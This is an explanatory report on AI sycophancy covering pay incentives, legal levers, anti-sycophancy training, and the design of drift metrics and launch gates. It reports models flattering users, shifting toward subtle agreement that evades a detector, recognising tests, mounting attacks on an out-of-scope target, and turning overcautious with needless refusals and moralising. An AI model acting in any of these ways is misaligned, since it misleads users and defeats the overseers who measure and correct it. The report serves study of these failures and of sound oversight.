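Engineers and researchers, not executives, write grading rubrics and choose the weight of a thumbs-up signal. The best figures on their pay come from the accounts of OpenAI's British subsidiary. Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var*, drawing on the *Guardian*, reports that the subsidiary had 110 employees in 2025, who shared £87 million in salaries. It also recorded £168 million in share-based pay, which is an accounting cost, not cash employees received. The average per employee was about £790,000 in salary and £1.5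 million in share-based pay, so roughly two-thirds of the total depends on OpenAI's value.

Anthropic's staff also hold a great deal of equity. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that options outstanding at the end of June 2026 were worth about $98 billion more than they would cost to exercise. That total doesn't show how much each person holds.

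Shares give each employee only a weak reason to make a model more agreeable. If an engineer with £1.5 million in OpenAI shares makes a change that raises the company's value by 0.1%, the engineer gains £1,500. At the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, all the owners together gain $852 million. If the same change also earns the engineer a good review and a 20% larger share grant the next year, it is worth about £300,000 to them.

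The same calculation applies when a company has to pay for harm. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over children's safety on Facebook and Instagram. A settlement that size would be about 2% of OpenAI's March valuation, and if the share price fell by the same proportion, the engineer would lose around £32,000. That is a substantial loss, but every employee's shares would fall by the same percentage, including those of employees who had argued against the launch.

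What reviewers reward therefore matters more than the total value of the shares, but there is little evidence about it. The daily-user target that accompanied OpenAI's "Code Orange" was a company goal, and the reporting doesn't establish whether anyone's bonus or promotion depended on reaching it. Because internal reviews are private, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI judges the staff who shape ChatGPT's personality partly on sycophancy or entirely on how much people use it.

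To settle the question, a company would have to say which measure it uses, whose reviews include it, how much it can change their pay, and who calculates the score. Who calculates the score matters because staff who design their own test could make it easier to pass. The company would not have to publish anyone's individual review.

### The precedent at Microsoft

Microsoft, another recipient of the letter, has linked pay to a different kind of safety, cybersecurity. In April 2024, a US government review board blamed avoidable errors at the company for a Chinese intrusion into customers' email accounts. The following month, Microsoft said it would base part of its senior leaders' pay on progress in meeting its security plans and milestones. It later added security to ordinary employees' performance reviews.

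The effect of linking pay to security is hard to isolate because Microsoft expanded a company-wide security programme at the same time. A fall in successful attacks could come from the engineering work, the incentives or luck. A serious breach wouldn't prove that the incentives had failed, since attackers also improve.

Microsoft's commitment shows that a large developer can tie both executive pay and staff reviews to something other than growth. It also illustrates a choice that a sycophancy target would raise. The developer could reward people for meeting milestones, such as running a sycophancy test before every release, or for outcomes, such as keeping unwarranted flips below 3%. If it rewarded only milestones, a leader could earn the full bonus while the models became more sycophantic.

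### Disclosure is compulsory, but a safety link may not be

US securities rules require companies to disclose executive pay but don't tell them what to reward. Cooley's *Executive Compensation*, a law firm's guide to drafting an S-1, explains that Item 402 of Regulation S-K requires details of top executives' salaries, equity awards and severance terms, along with directors' pay. Larger companies must also include a discussion and analysis of how they pay executives. Anthropic did not claim the "emerging growth company" status that would exempt it from this requirement. If it gave its chief executive a formal sycophancy target, investors would probably learn of it from that discussion, but the rule doesn't cover the performance reviews of the engineers who train Claude.

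The attorneys general asked companies to commit to item 7, but did not claim that any existing law requires it. They warned that companies with inadequate safeguards might be breaking state laws on warnings, defective products, deceptive practices and children's privacy. Those laws can make sycophancy expensive for a company, but they don't specify how it should judge its staff. Anthropic's duty to balance profit against its public purpose could justify a safety target in executive pay, but the duty as the company describes it doesn't require one.

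The lawsuits of October 2026 could still produce a link to pay. According to press accounts, the states are seeking penalties, damages, an end to misleading safety claims and changes to how ChatGPT works, none of which directly concerns pay. But a settlement can go beyond what a court would order, and Meta's included stronger child-safety measures on its platforms. The states could ask OpenAI for the commitment in item 7 as a condition of settling, which would make it enforceable for the first time.

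## What happens when training penalises agreement

A sycophancy target in a bonus plan or a legal settlement would achieve little unless developers could meet it. Several methods make models agree less with mistaken users, at least in short tests, but researchers have had more trouble doing this without making models worse at accepting good corrections.

### The same answer with and without the user's opinion

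When a model answers a neutral question well, a developer can use that reply to teach it how to answer when the user states an opinion. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, did this in three steps:

1. They gave the model a multiple-choice question and saved its reply.
2. They added a sentence in which the user favours a wrong option, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?"
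3. They fine-tuned the model to give the saved reply to the altered question.

They also tried a variant that works on activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. It trains the model to have the same activations over the part of the prompt after the user's opinion as it would without that opinion. For comparison, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model.

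The table shows how often two Google models avoided the user's wrong option on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and how accurate they were when the user gave no opinion.

| Training | Gemini 2.5 Flash: avoided wrong option | Accuracy | Gemma 3 27B: avoided wrong option | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 90.3% | 67.8% | 81.4% |
| Match own neutral reply | 89.2% | 89.1% | 79.5% | 82.3% |
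| Match own neutral activations | 86.7% | 87.8% | 80.1% | 83.3% |
| DPO | 73.0% | 89.6% | 72.5% | 82.9% |
| Copy replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.4% | 66.4% | 73.0% | 79.7% |

Training Gemini to match its own neutral replies cut its rate of choosing the wrong option from 14.0% to 10.8%, but lowered its accuracy by about one point. Gemma improved much more, with no loss of accuracy. The training questions came from different exams than the test questions, so the effect carried over to unfamiliar questions. However, training and testing used the same kind of pressure, and every test was a single exchange.

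In 2023, Wei and colleagues proposed an earlier method that uses synthetic examples in which the user's opinion is irrelevant to the answer. A developer takes questions with known answers, adds invented users with randomly chosen opinions, and fine-tunes the model to answer from the facts. One user might insist that Australia's capital is Canberra and another that it is Sydney, but the target answer is Canberra in both cases. According to the summary in *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), the method significantly reduced sycophancy on new prompts. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, object that it transfers poorly to other kinds of pressure.

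The source of the example answers also matters. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on replies from the older, weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini's accuracy fell by 24 points and it gave in to users more often. A developer that reuses an old anti-sycophancy dataset could therefore make a newer model worse.

### A penalty subtracted from the reward

The most literal way to penalise agreement is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward whenever a model agrees with the user. In the earlier illustration of preference training, raters slightly preferred agreement, and training raised agreement with a false claim from 20% to 65%. Suppose the raters have the same slight preference when the user's claim is true, and the starting model agrees with true claims 90% of the time. A fixed penalty then has these effects:

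| Penalty for agreeing | Agrees with a false claim | Agrees with a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 90% |
| 0.4 | 3% | 55% |

The larger penalty nearly eliminates agreement with false claims, but it also makes the model reject almost half of the true ones. Avoiding this requires a reward that depends on why the model agreed.

Mohsin and colleagues designed a reward that tries to do so. They built 800 groups of prompts on mathematics, physics, political science and matters of opinion. Each group has one question and two sets of evidence that support opposite answers. A user who claims some authority always backs the same answer, so the evidence supports the user in half of the prompts and contradicts them in the other half. For factual questions, the reward is:

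reward = α × correctness + β × fit with the evidence + γ × resistance to pressure + ε × following contrary evidence − δ × agreement

The Greek letters are weights that the researchers chose. To score resistance, they compare each reply with what the model wrote from the same evidence without pressure, so the model isn't penalised for changing its answer when the evidence changes. The agreement term measures hedging and similarity to the user's opinion. It applies even when the evidence supports the user, and the other terms then have to outweigh it.

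Mohsin and colleagues tested five small open models on prompts from Sharma and colleagues in which a user suggests a wrong answer. Training reduced sycophancy by 15 to 17 percentage points, although the training did not include this form of pressure. Llama 3.1 8B's rate, for example, fell from 71.5% to 55.0%. All five models still gave in more than half the time.

The trained models scored 11 to 18 points lower on unwarranted validation and indirectness when responding to ELEPHANT's requests for advice. Training did not reduce their acceptance of users' flawed framing or their moral sycophancy. The paper's main results include no test of the models' general knowledge or of how helpful people found them.

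The researchers removed the reward terms one at a time. Without the agreement penalty, Llama's score for hedging and generic agreement rose from 0 to 0.29, while its resistance to pressure barely changed. Without the resistance term, which compares an answer with an unpressured reply, its answers moved about five times as far under pressure. The reward's benefit thus came mainly from that comparison. The agreement penalty seems to have prevented hedging that the other terms would otherwise have encouraged.

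Hedging was a problem in early training runs too. Without a minimum length, the model's replies shrank to fewer than 60 tokens and committed to very little. Mohsin and colleagues fixed this by first fine-tuning the model on its unpressured replies and then limiting how much reinforcement learning could change it. Fine-tuning alone made Llama less likely to keep its stance under strong pressure on factual questions. It did so 95.3% of the time before training, 80.9% after fine-tuning and 97.1% after the full process.

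In 2024, Papadatos and Freedman trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to detect signs of sycophancy in a reward model's activations, and used its output to lower the reward. *A Few Bad Neurons* reports that this measurably reduced sycophancy in several open models when best-of-N sampling used the adjusted reward.

### Refusing good corrections

In Irpan and colleagues' tests, the user's suggestion was always wrong, so a model that ignored users would have done well. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested both whether models resist wrong suggestions and whether they accept valid corrections. When a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. When its first answer was wrong, the model received a reference note supporting the right one, either without comment or as the user's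 own view.

They then used DPO to train four small open models. One version of each model learned only to keep correct answers under pressure, and another also learned to correct its mistakes when given evidence. The table shows the changes for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points.

| Questions | Training | Right answers abandoned | Mistakes corrected, note without comment | Mistakes corrected, note as user's view |
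|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions | Resist pressure | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| Misconceptions | Both | −20.8 | +11.9 | +11.9 |
| Obscure facts | Resist pressure | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| Obscure facts | Both | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |
| Fact-checking | Resist pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Fact-checking | Both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| Mathematics | Resist pressure | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |
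| Mathematics | Both | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 |

The mathematics results look most like learned distrust of users. After training to resist pressure, the model corrected fewer mistakes in both conditions, but the drop was almost three times as large when the user presented the explanation as their own view. Even before this training, all four models gave users' evidence less weight than unattributed evidence, by 7 to 15 points on average.

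Across the three models that learned to resist pressure, Ma and colleagues count a trade-off in 9 of 12 cases. The problem is less uniform than this suggests, because the count includes a 3-point loss on misconceptions that came with a 26.6-point gain in resistance. Training on both skills improved both in 9 of 16 cases, so it can avoid the trade-off, but not reliably.

A simple combined score would be the share of mistakes corrected after good evidence minus the share of right answers abandoned under pressure. A model that never changes its answer scores 0, and so does one that always changes it. Before the extra training, Llama 3.1 averaged 60.7 − 70.5 = −9.8, and Qwen3 8B averaged 53.7 − 17.1 = 36.6. When notes were given without comment, training Llama to resist pressure raised its score by 51.5 points on obscure facts and lowered it by 20.8 on fact-checking. The score treats the two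 errors as equally bad, which may be wrong for some uses. A medical assistant that rejects a nurse's correct warning could do more harm than one that abandons a right answer to a trivia question.

Oddly, training Qwen3 to resist pressure made it yield more often on all four sets of questions. DPO also made Gemini 2.5 Flash more sycophantic in Irpan and colleagues' experiment. Both models had been fairly resistant beforehand. The cause is unclear, but a developer whose model already resists pressure can't assume that this training will help.

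*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) gives another reason for caution about synthetic examples. In its test, a user tentatively suggested the right answers to 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly. Models fine-tuned on anti-sycophancy examples accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections. The paper's own method, which uses reinforcement learning to improve how a model reasons about a user's suggestion, raised acceptance to between 64.8% and 79.6%.

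Some rejections in that test were reasonable, because the user gave no evidence and sounded unsure. Ma and colleagues' reference notes are a better test of whether a model updates when it should. But the notes always supported the truth, so the experiment doesn't show how well a trained model would recognise bad evidence.

*Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that even an uninformative challenge can prompt a model to correct itself if it has room to reason before answering. Steering a model away from sycophancy can therefore suppress useful reconsideration, and how much it does so may depend on how long the model's replies can be. A test that demands one-word answers could be misleading about how the same training would affect an ordinary chat.

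### Changing internal activations

Ma and colleagues' work on activations offers one explanation for the lost corrections. They measured how a model's activations changed when a user applied pressure and when the model received evidence. The two shifts pointed in broadly similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Of the 50 neurons most involved in each behaviour on the misconception questions, 32 to 45 were the same.

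Activation steering uses directions like these to change a model's behaviour without retraining it. A researcher adds a chosen direction to the activations, or subtracts it, as the model produces its answer. Because the directions overlap, subtracting the one for yielding also weakens the response to evidence. Ma and colleagues tried removing the shared part. If y is the direction for yielding and u the direction for updating, the adjusted direction is:

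y′ = y − (the part of y that points along u)

Ma and colleagues tested 36 combinations of model, steering location and goal on the misconception questions. Before the adjustment, 5 combinations improved the response to evidence without making the model yield more, and afterwards 10 did. The best setting for Llama 3.1 reduced yielding by 9.4 points and raised corrections by 1.5 to 4.5 points, but the best setting for Qwen3 didn't reduce yielding at all. These are the best results from many attempts, and they describe the work as preliminary.

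Irpan and colleagues got a larger effect with a less practical method. For the small model Gemma 2 2B, they replaced the activations on a prompt containing the user's opinion with those from a neutral version of the prompt. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. This method requires the neutral prompt, which a developer usually doesn't have in a real conversation. Training the model to reproduce the neutral activations on its own raised the figure to only 64% and lowered the model's accuracy by 2.4 points.

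### Written principles and Claude Sonnet 5

A developer can also write down how an assistant should handle disagreement and use the document in training. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model judges replies against written principles, and its judgements help train the assistant. The principles can include both candour and kindness, but their effect depends on how the judging model interprets each one.

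Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 5 towards the values in its constitution for Claude, according to the model's *System Card* (30 June 2026). The card doesn't isolate the effect of the constitution or identify which changes in training reduced sycophancy. The card is still the most useful evidence here about overcorrection in a released model, because it covers both unwarranted praise and discouragement.

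In a behavioural audit of about 2,900 simulated sessions per model, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 4.6, including with users who appeared dangerously delusional. A separate test, MASK, checks whether a model contradicts its own stated belief under pressure from a user or system prompt. Sonnet 5 did so on 3.1% of prompts, compared with 13.3% for Sonnet 4.6.

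Sonnet 5 improved on sycophancy but produced slightly more "wet blanket" responses, Anthropic's term for an excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising tone. Anthropic considers the two changes "potentially linked". The model refused harmless requests about as often as its predecessor and was no warmer. People who tried it before release described a cooler, more reserved tone in personal conversations, along with preachiness and too much hedging on factual questions.

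A slight rise in the average can hide a larger one where it matters. The judge scored every session for discouragement, including sessions in which the subject was unlikely to arise. If only a tenth of the sessions gave the model a real opportunity to discourage someone, a rise of 0.1 in the overall average, on a scale that goes up to 10, would mean a rise of a full point in those sessions. (These numbers are invented, since Anthropic shows the real scores only in charts.)

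Some of the caution may be unrelated to training against sycophancy. On a test of factual recall, Sonnet 5 declined to answer 26.6% of questions, more than any other Claude model in the comparison. It gave fewer wrong answers than Sonnet 4.6, but its share of correct answers was the lowest in the group. Anthropic warns that this may reflect a problem in the second half of the training run.

Invented objections are harder to detect than a cold tone. A model might warmly tell a user that a sound business plan has a serious flaw. The wet blanket score might not detect this, and Ma and colleagues' test covers only questions with known answers. Researchers could check for invented objections by giving models work that experts consider sound and having the experts mark which objections are valid.

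### Long conversations

Most of the training experiments stop after one or two exchanges, so their gains may be less durable than they look. Suppose a user objects 25 times and each objection has an independent 10% chance of making the model give in. The model then gives in at some point in 93% of conversations. Training that halves the chance to 5% reduces this only to 72%. Real objections aren't independent, but the calculation shows why a model that improves greatly on single objections could still give in during most long conversations.

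Prompt instructions haven't reliably substituted for training. Liu and colleagues told models either to be sceptical of information from the user or not to agree with statements just because the user made them. After seven challenges, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy was 4.2% to 9.3% with the first instruction, about as low as with no instruction, and slightly lower still with the second, at 2.9% to 6.4%. These were small models from 2024, so newer ones may follow such instructions better.

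Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) found in *SWAY* that telling models not to be sycophantic helped moderately and could backfire. Asking a model instead to consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite reduced sycophancy to near zero across six models, without suppressing their response to genuine evidence. The method is promising because it makes the model compare two situations instead of distrusting the user, but it is unclear whether the effect would last as a user keeps arguing.

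Sonnet 5 also kept its desirable traits better than Sonnet 4.6 in very long conversations. Anthropic's measure covers character in general, so the improvement isn't direct evidence of less agreement drift.

### Whether developers lack the means

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to reducing simple agreement with errors. Irpan and colleagues' method needs one round of fine-tuning on replies the model writes itself, and Mohsin and colleagues used only 800 groups of prompts. A large developer can afford far more than either. It also controls the earlier stages of training, and *Don't Blame The Preferences* recommends starting there, with the selection of pretraining text and example answers.

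Developers can therefore reduce a model's agreement with users who suggest a wrong answer or object without a reason, and must decide how far to do so, which is partly a decision about what to reward. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) argues for giving user satisfaction less weight where it conflicts with an appropriate correction. A developer could do that without penalising warmth, but would have to accept that some users will like the corrected model less, as happened with GPT-5.

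Companies can more plausibly say they don't know how to fix the remaining problems. Mohsin and colleagues' training didn't make models better at challenging a flawed premise or a user's account of a moral dispute, and no published work shows any of the training methods stopping drift over dozens of turns. A company that sincerely wanted less agreement in these cases might still not know how to get it without teaching the model to dismiss users who are right.

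## Whether a drift metric would change what developers train for

A company could measure agreement drift every week without ever changing a model in response. The measurement matters only if someone who can stop a decision or alter a training run sees it.

### From a number to a changed model

In April 2025, some of OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but the company used its hallucination and deception tests mostly to track overall progress. Users' thumbs ratings influenced training more directly than either kind of test because they were part of the reward. A sycophancy score without a rule for acting on it would have given managers one more number to weigh against A/B results that favoured the launch.

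Each change in the April update had looked harmless on its own, so testing them separately for drift might have found nothing. The test has to cover the combined model, and staff have to run it early enough to retrain the model if it fails.

Anthropic has published a case in which measuring sycophancy led to different training. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), it sampled a million conversations from March and April and used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in those where people sought guidance. The classifier judged whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly (Anthropic, quoted in Willison 2026). It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

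Relationship conversations contained the most cases of sycophancy because they were so common. Anthropic staff therefore studied the situations in which Claude tended to be sycophantic and used them to create synthetic training examples about relationships. Claude Opus 4.7, which was trained on those examples, had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance and also improved in other areas.

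The people who saw the number were able to change the training data, and they did so without needing a pass mark or a bonus. It is less clear how far the result applies to drift, because the classifier combines several behaviours. For example, Claude might have become more measured in its praise without getting better at holding a position through repeated objections. Other differences between the two versions could also have contributed to the result.

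### Four uses of the same metric

A company could measure drift as the share of test conversations in which a model comes to agree with the user without good reason. It could then publish the score, require a passing score before launch, include the score in the training reward or link it to staff pay.

| Use | Who or what responds | What it can change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published score | Customers, journalists and regulators | Sales and reputation | The company chooses the test |
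| Launch gate | Managers who approve releases | Whether a model goes out | A bad model can pass by luck |
| Term in the reward | The training algorithm | How the model replies | Training exploits the detector's mistakes |
| Term in pay | Staff and executives | Anything they control, including the test | Effort shifts to whatever the score covers |

A published score does little to protect users directly, since even the informed users simulated by Chandra and colleagues could spiral into false beliefs. It is more useful for putting pressure on the developer, provided that buyers or regulators care about the result.

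A launch gate can stop a model from being released. Its tests can also be slower and better than those used in training, because the company runs them only a few times per release and can pay experts to read the transcripts. But a gate is vulnerable to repeated attempts. If the limit is 5% and a model's real rate is 6%, the model will pass a test of 1,000 conversations about 10% of the time. If a team submits ten such models and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 65%.

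Penalising drift in the training reward would affect the model most directly, but it requires an automatic detector that can grade a huge number of replies. Tying employees' pay to drift could influence decisions that no reward formula covers, such as which training examples to buy or how much weight to give users' ratings. Whether it would is uncertain, since even Microsoft, which tied pay to security, made too many other changes at the same time to isolate the effect.

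The company shouldn't rely on one test for all four uses. Once a test's score is part of the reward, a good result on that test before launch may show only that the model has learned to pass it.

### Holmstrom and Milgrom's agent with several tasks

In economics, a principal is someone who hires an agent to act on their behalf. In the standard models, the agent had a single task, which made it puzzling that so many employers pay fixed wages instead of rewarding results. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained this by modelling an agent with several tasks, some of them hard to measure.

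One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Teachers might also raise scores without teaching anything. In 1989, a school in South Carolina caught a teacher giving her classes answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

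In a simple version of the model, the agent puts effort t₁ into a task that the principal can measure and t₂ into one that the principal can't. The principal's benefit is B(t₁, t₂), the agent's personal cost is C(t₁, t₂), and the agent receives:

pay = fixed wage + α × (t₁ + noise)

Here α is the bonus rate. The agent adds effort to a task until the burden of a little more equals the extra pay it brings. Suppose this burden depends only on total effort, so an extra hour is equally burdensome on either task. The measured task pays α for that hour and the other pays nothing, so the agent puts all its effort into the measured task whenever the bonus is positive.

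With no bonus, the agent has no financial reason to favour either task. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus and will divide that work between the tasks as the principal asks. A fixed wage is therefore best if the unmeasured task is essential, even when the principal can measure the other task well.

Often the tasks compete only partly. Leaving out an adjustment for the risk that an uncertain bonus imposes on the agent, the best bonus rate is then:

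α = B₁ − d × B₂

B₁ is the value to the principal of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more on the unmeasured task. The displacement rate, d, is how much effort the agent takes from the unmeasured task for each extra unit on the measured one. If the tasks support each other, d is negative and the principal should offer a larger bonus.

### Growth is easy to measure and drift is hard

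Managers at an AI company can measure growth better than drift. An A/B test with a million users in each group can estimate a daily return rate of 50% to within about 0.1 percentage points. A drift test of 1,000 conversations can estimate a rate of 50% only to within about 3 points, and people may still disagree about whether the judge model labelled drift correctly.

Suppose a unit of growth work is worth 1 to the company and displaces 0.6 units of work on drift. The best growth bonus then depends on how much the company values work on drift:

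| Value of a unit of drift work | Best bonus rate for growth |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.94 |
| 1 | 1 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.40 |
| 2 | 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.20 |

In the last row, the company would do best to discourage growth work. In the first row, it would pay nearly the full bonus, and its drift problem would have little to do with measurement. The formula uses the value to the company, which may be much smaller than the value to its users. Lawsuits and lost customers can narrow that gap, but a better drift metric alone can't. So the multitask model explains why a company that wants less sycophancy might fail to get it, but it doesn't explain what would make an indifferent company care.

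The tasks may also conflict more than they do in the model. A teacher who spends an hour on test preparation only has one hour less for everything else, whereas an engineer who makes an assistant more flattering can raise the growth measure and worsen drift with the same change.

Holmstrom and Milgrom offer alternatives to paying for the badly measured task. A principal can weaken the rewards for competing work, or restrict what the agent may do, as a launch gate does. They also show that separating the measurable tasks from the rest into different jobs can help, with strong incentives only for the measurable ones. An AI company might pay a sales team by results and give the people who judge a model's behaviour a fixed salary and the power to block a release.

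This resembles the request by the attorneys general to keep revenue out of safety decisions, but work on safety is hard to separate from work on growth. The weight a developer gives to users' ratings affects both growth and drift, so someone has to decide between them. Staff on fixed salaries may also own shares, which would give them a stake in growth.

A bonus based on an imperfect drift score would recreate the original problem. Staff working on drift would have a reason to reduce the obvious agreement that the test detects and neglect the subtle kind that it misses.

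### A penalty that catches the obvious cases

Training can produce the same shift even if no one intends to cheat. Suppose a user makes a false claim and the starting model answers correctly 80% of the time. It agrees openly in 10% of replies and subtly in the other 10%, by leaving out the main objection or framing the facts in the user's favour. The correct answer gets a reward of 0, both kinds of agreement get 0.2, and beta is 0.1.

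The reward formula used earlier multiplies the probability of each agreeing reply by exp(0.2 / 0.1), or about 7.39, before rescaling:

- correct: 0.80 × 1 = 0.80
- obvious agreement: 0.10 × 7.39 ≈ 0.74
- subtle agreement: 0.10 × 7.39 ≈ 0.74

The total is 2.28, of which agreement makes up 1.48, or 65%.

The company then adds a penalty of 0.3 whenever a detector finds agreement. The detector catches 90% of obvious cases and 10% of subtle ones, and its misses are random, so it might catch a reply on one reading that it missed on another. The average penalty is 0.27 for obvious agreement and 0.03 for subtle agreement, which leaves average rewards of −0.07 and 0.17:

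- correct: 0.80 × 1 = 0.80
- obvious agreement: 0.10 × exp(−0.07 / 0.1) ≈ 0.05
- subtle agreement: 0.10 × exp(0.17 / 0.1) ≈ 0.55

Agreement now makes up 0.60 of the 1.40 total, or 43%. The last column of the table shows the result if the detector instead misses the same replies every time.

| | Starting model | Training, no penalty | Penalty, random misses | Penalty, fixed misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
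| Correct | 80% | 35% | 57% | 51% |
| Obvious agreement | 10% | 32% | 4% | 7% |
| Subtle agreement | 10% | 32% | 39% | 42% |
| True total agreement | 20% | 65% | 43% | 49% |
| Agreement the detector reports | 10% | 32% | 7% | 2% |

With random misses, measured agreement falls by about 78%, but true agreement falls by only about 34%. Measured agreement is now lower than it was for the starting model, even though the trained model agrees with false claims more than twice as often. Subtle agreement has become more common because the penalty makes obvious agreement less rewarding by comparison.

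This is an example of Goodhart's law. In its popular form, the law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Here the detector is as accurate on each kind of agreement as before, but its overall score becomes misleading because training changes the mix of replies.

A penalty works less well when the detector always misses the same replies than when it misses replies at random. With random misses, a larger penalty would keep helping, and a penalty of 1 would reduce true agreement to about 25%. If the detector always misses the same replies, even an unlimited penalty would leave true agreement at 48%, because the model could keep using those replies. A larger penalty also does more damage wherever the detector mistakes justified agreement for sycophancy.

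In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing agreement with false claims. In the notation used here, it is:

penalty = beta × ln(m₁ / m₀)

As before, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r / beta) over the starting model's agreeing and correcting answers. In this example, the penalty is 0.1 × ln(7.39 / 1), or 0.2. With a perfect detector, this penalty would return agreement to the original 20%, and a penalty of 0.3 would reduce it to about 8%.

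The calculation assumes that the developer knows when the user is wrong and can reliably recognise agreement. Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical detector will make mistakes and that training may exploit the systematic ones. They proposed the minimal penalty on theoretical grounds and did not train a model to test it.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* describes a similar weakness in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice. Longer answers can score higher because they have more chances to include something that earns a point. OpenAI therefore deducts points from answers longer than 2,000 characters and adds points to shorter ones. Without this adjustment, GPT-5.5 beats GPT-5.6 Sol by 58.4 to 55.6, but with it Sol leads by 57.0 to 56.5. A drift score might need a comparable adjustment for hedging, since a model could avoid drift by never taking a position.

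### Why a metric might work

The testers who disliked the April 2025 update could only cite a general unease, while the user data was favourable. If the model had exceeded a published limit on sycophancy, managers would have had to break a rule to launch it. Georgetown Law proposes that companies publish their approval procedures and record who authorised each release, which would make it easier to hold a manager responsible for overruling a failed test.

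A score can also weaken the position of safety staff. If a model passes, managers can cite the result against anyone who still has doubts, even though the test may catch only crude flattery. The company could avoid this by making a passing score necessary for launch but not sufficient. Such a rule would be consistent with OpenAI's promise to act on qualitative concerns.

If all the main developers ran the same drift test, a company worried about losing users to a more agreeable rival could check whether that rival was growing because its model flattered people or because it was more useful. Business customers could use the results when choosing a supplier, and a developer with a good score would have a reason to advertise it.

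Developers use different tests and change them, so their results can't yet be compared with each other or over time. Georgetown Law has criticised OpenAI for warning that future figures on users' mental health might not be comparable with earlier ones. An outside organisation could run a common test, but it would put little pressure on a developer whose customers didn't care about the result.

### Why it might not

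The detection example is a fair warning about gaming, but it doesn't justify giving up on measurement, because even the poor detector reduced true agreement from 65% to 43%. The danger is that the company would believe it had reduced agreement much further and stop looking for what remained.

Penalties can also affect behaviour in cases that a developer did not penalise. OpenAI penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in Astra's training, then gave the model extremely hard security exercises with a tempting target planted outside the assigned task. Astra never mounted a substantial attack on that target, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 55.4% of runs. OpenAI had not built training exercises specifically for this test, so Astra may have learned something more general than how to pass it. But the two models differ in other ways, and Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that the tasks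 were deliberately impossible.

Models' awareness of being tested is a second problem for any launch gate. A developer can check whether awareness explains a good score by excluding the affected samples. When OpenAI did this in its simulation of coding work, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious misbehaviour flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all samples.

That check is useful, but it detects awareness only when a model writes it down. OpenAI also reports that Astra has more control over its reasoning trace than earlier models. Tests based on ordinary conversations work better because they give the model fewer clues that it is being tested.

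The hardest objection is competition for users, since a company that makes its model agree less may lose users to one that doesn't. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) provide evidence against this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to someone else. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning. Some then talked to an ordinary chatbot, some talked to a version prompted to be more sycophantic, and some didn't talk to a chatbot.

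The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning, and the more sycophantic version was 59 points more likely. Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent the experiment's opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, they found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time.

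These results count against the idea that competition will make models ever more flattering. They don't show that a company could reduce sycophancy without losing users, because the experiment included no version less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may be close to the level of validation that users like best. If so, competition would discourage developers from making models either more or less validating, and a drift metric that pushed a model below that level would still have a commercial cost.

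The decisions also differ from the personal conflicts in Cheng and colleagues' and Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, where people tended to prefer the sycophantic model. People may want support when describing an argument with a partner but information when deciding how to invest. Reducing drift could therefore hurt a company's business more in some kinds of conversation than in others.

### Design choices that matter

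The people who train a model should not be able to see the prompts or the grader used to decide whether it passes. OpenAI built some of Astra's alignment tests after training had finished. Half the prompts in its fixed sets of jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards) came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. A drift test could include simulated users whose tactics never appeared in training.

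An imperfect second detector can still reveal gaming. In the earlier example, suppose an outside grader caught 90% of both obvious and subtle agreement. It would show agreement falling from 58% to 38%, a drop of about 34%, while the company's own detector showed a drop of 78%. The gap would suggest that training had shifted agreement into forms the company's detector tends to miss.

Hidden tests become less reliable with repeated use, because every result gives developers information about how to pass the next time. Limiting attempts would help, as would replacing some prompts for each release and testing older models on the new prompts.

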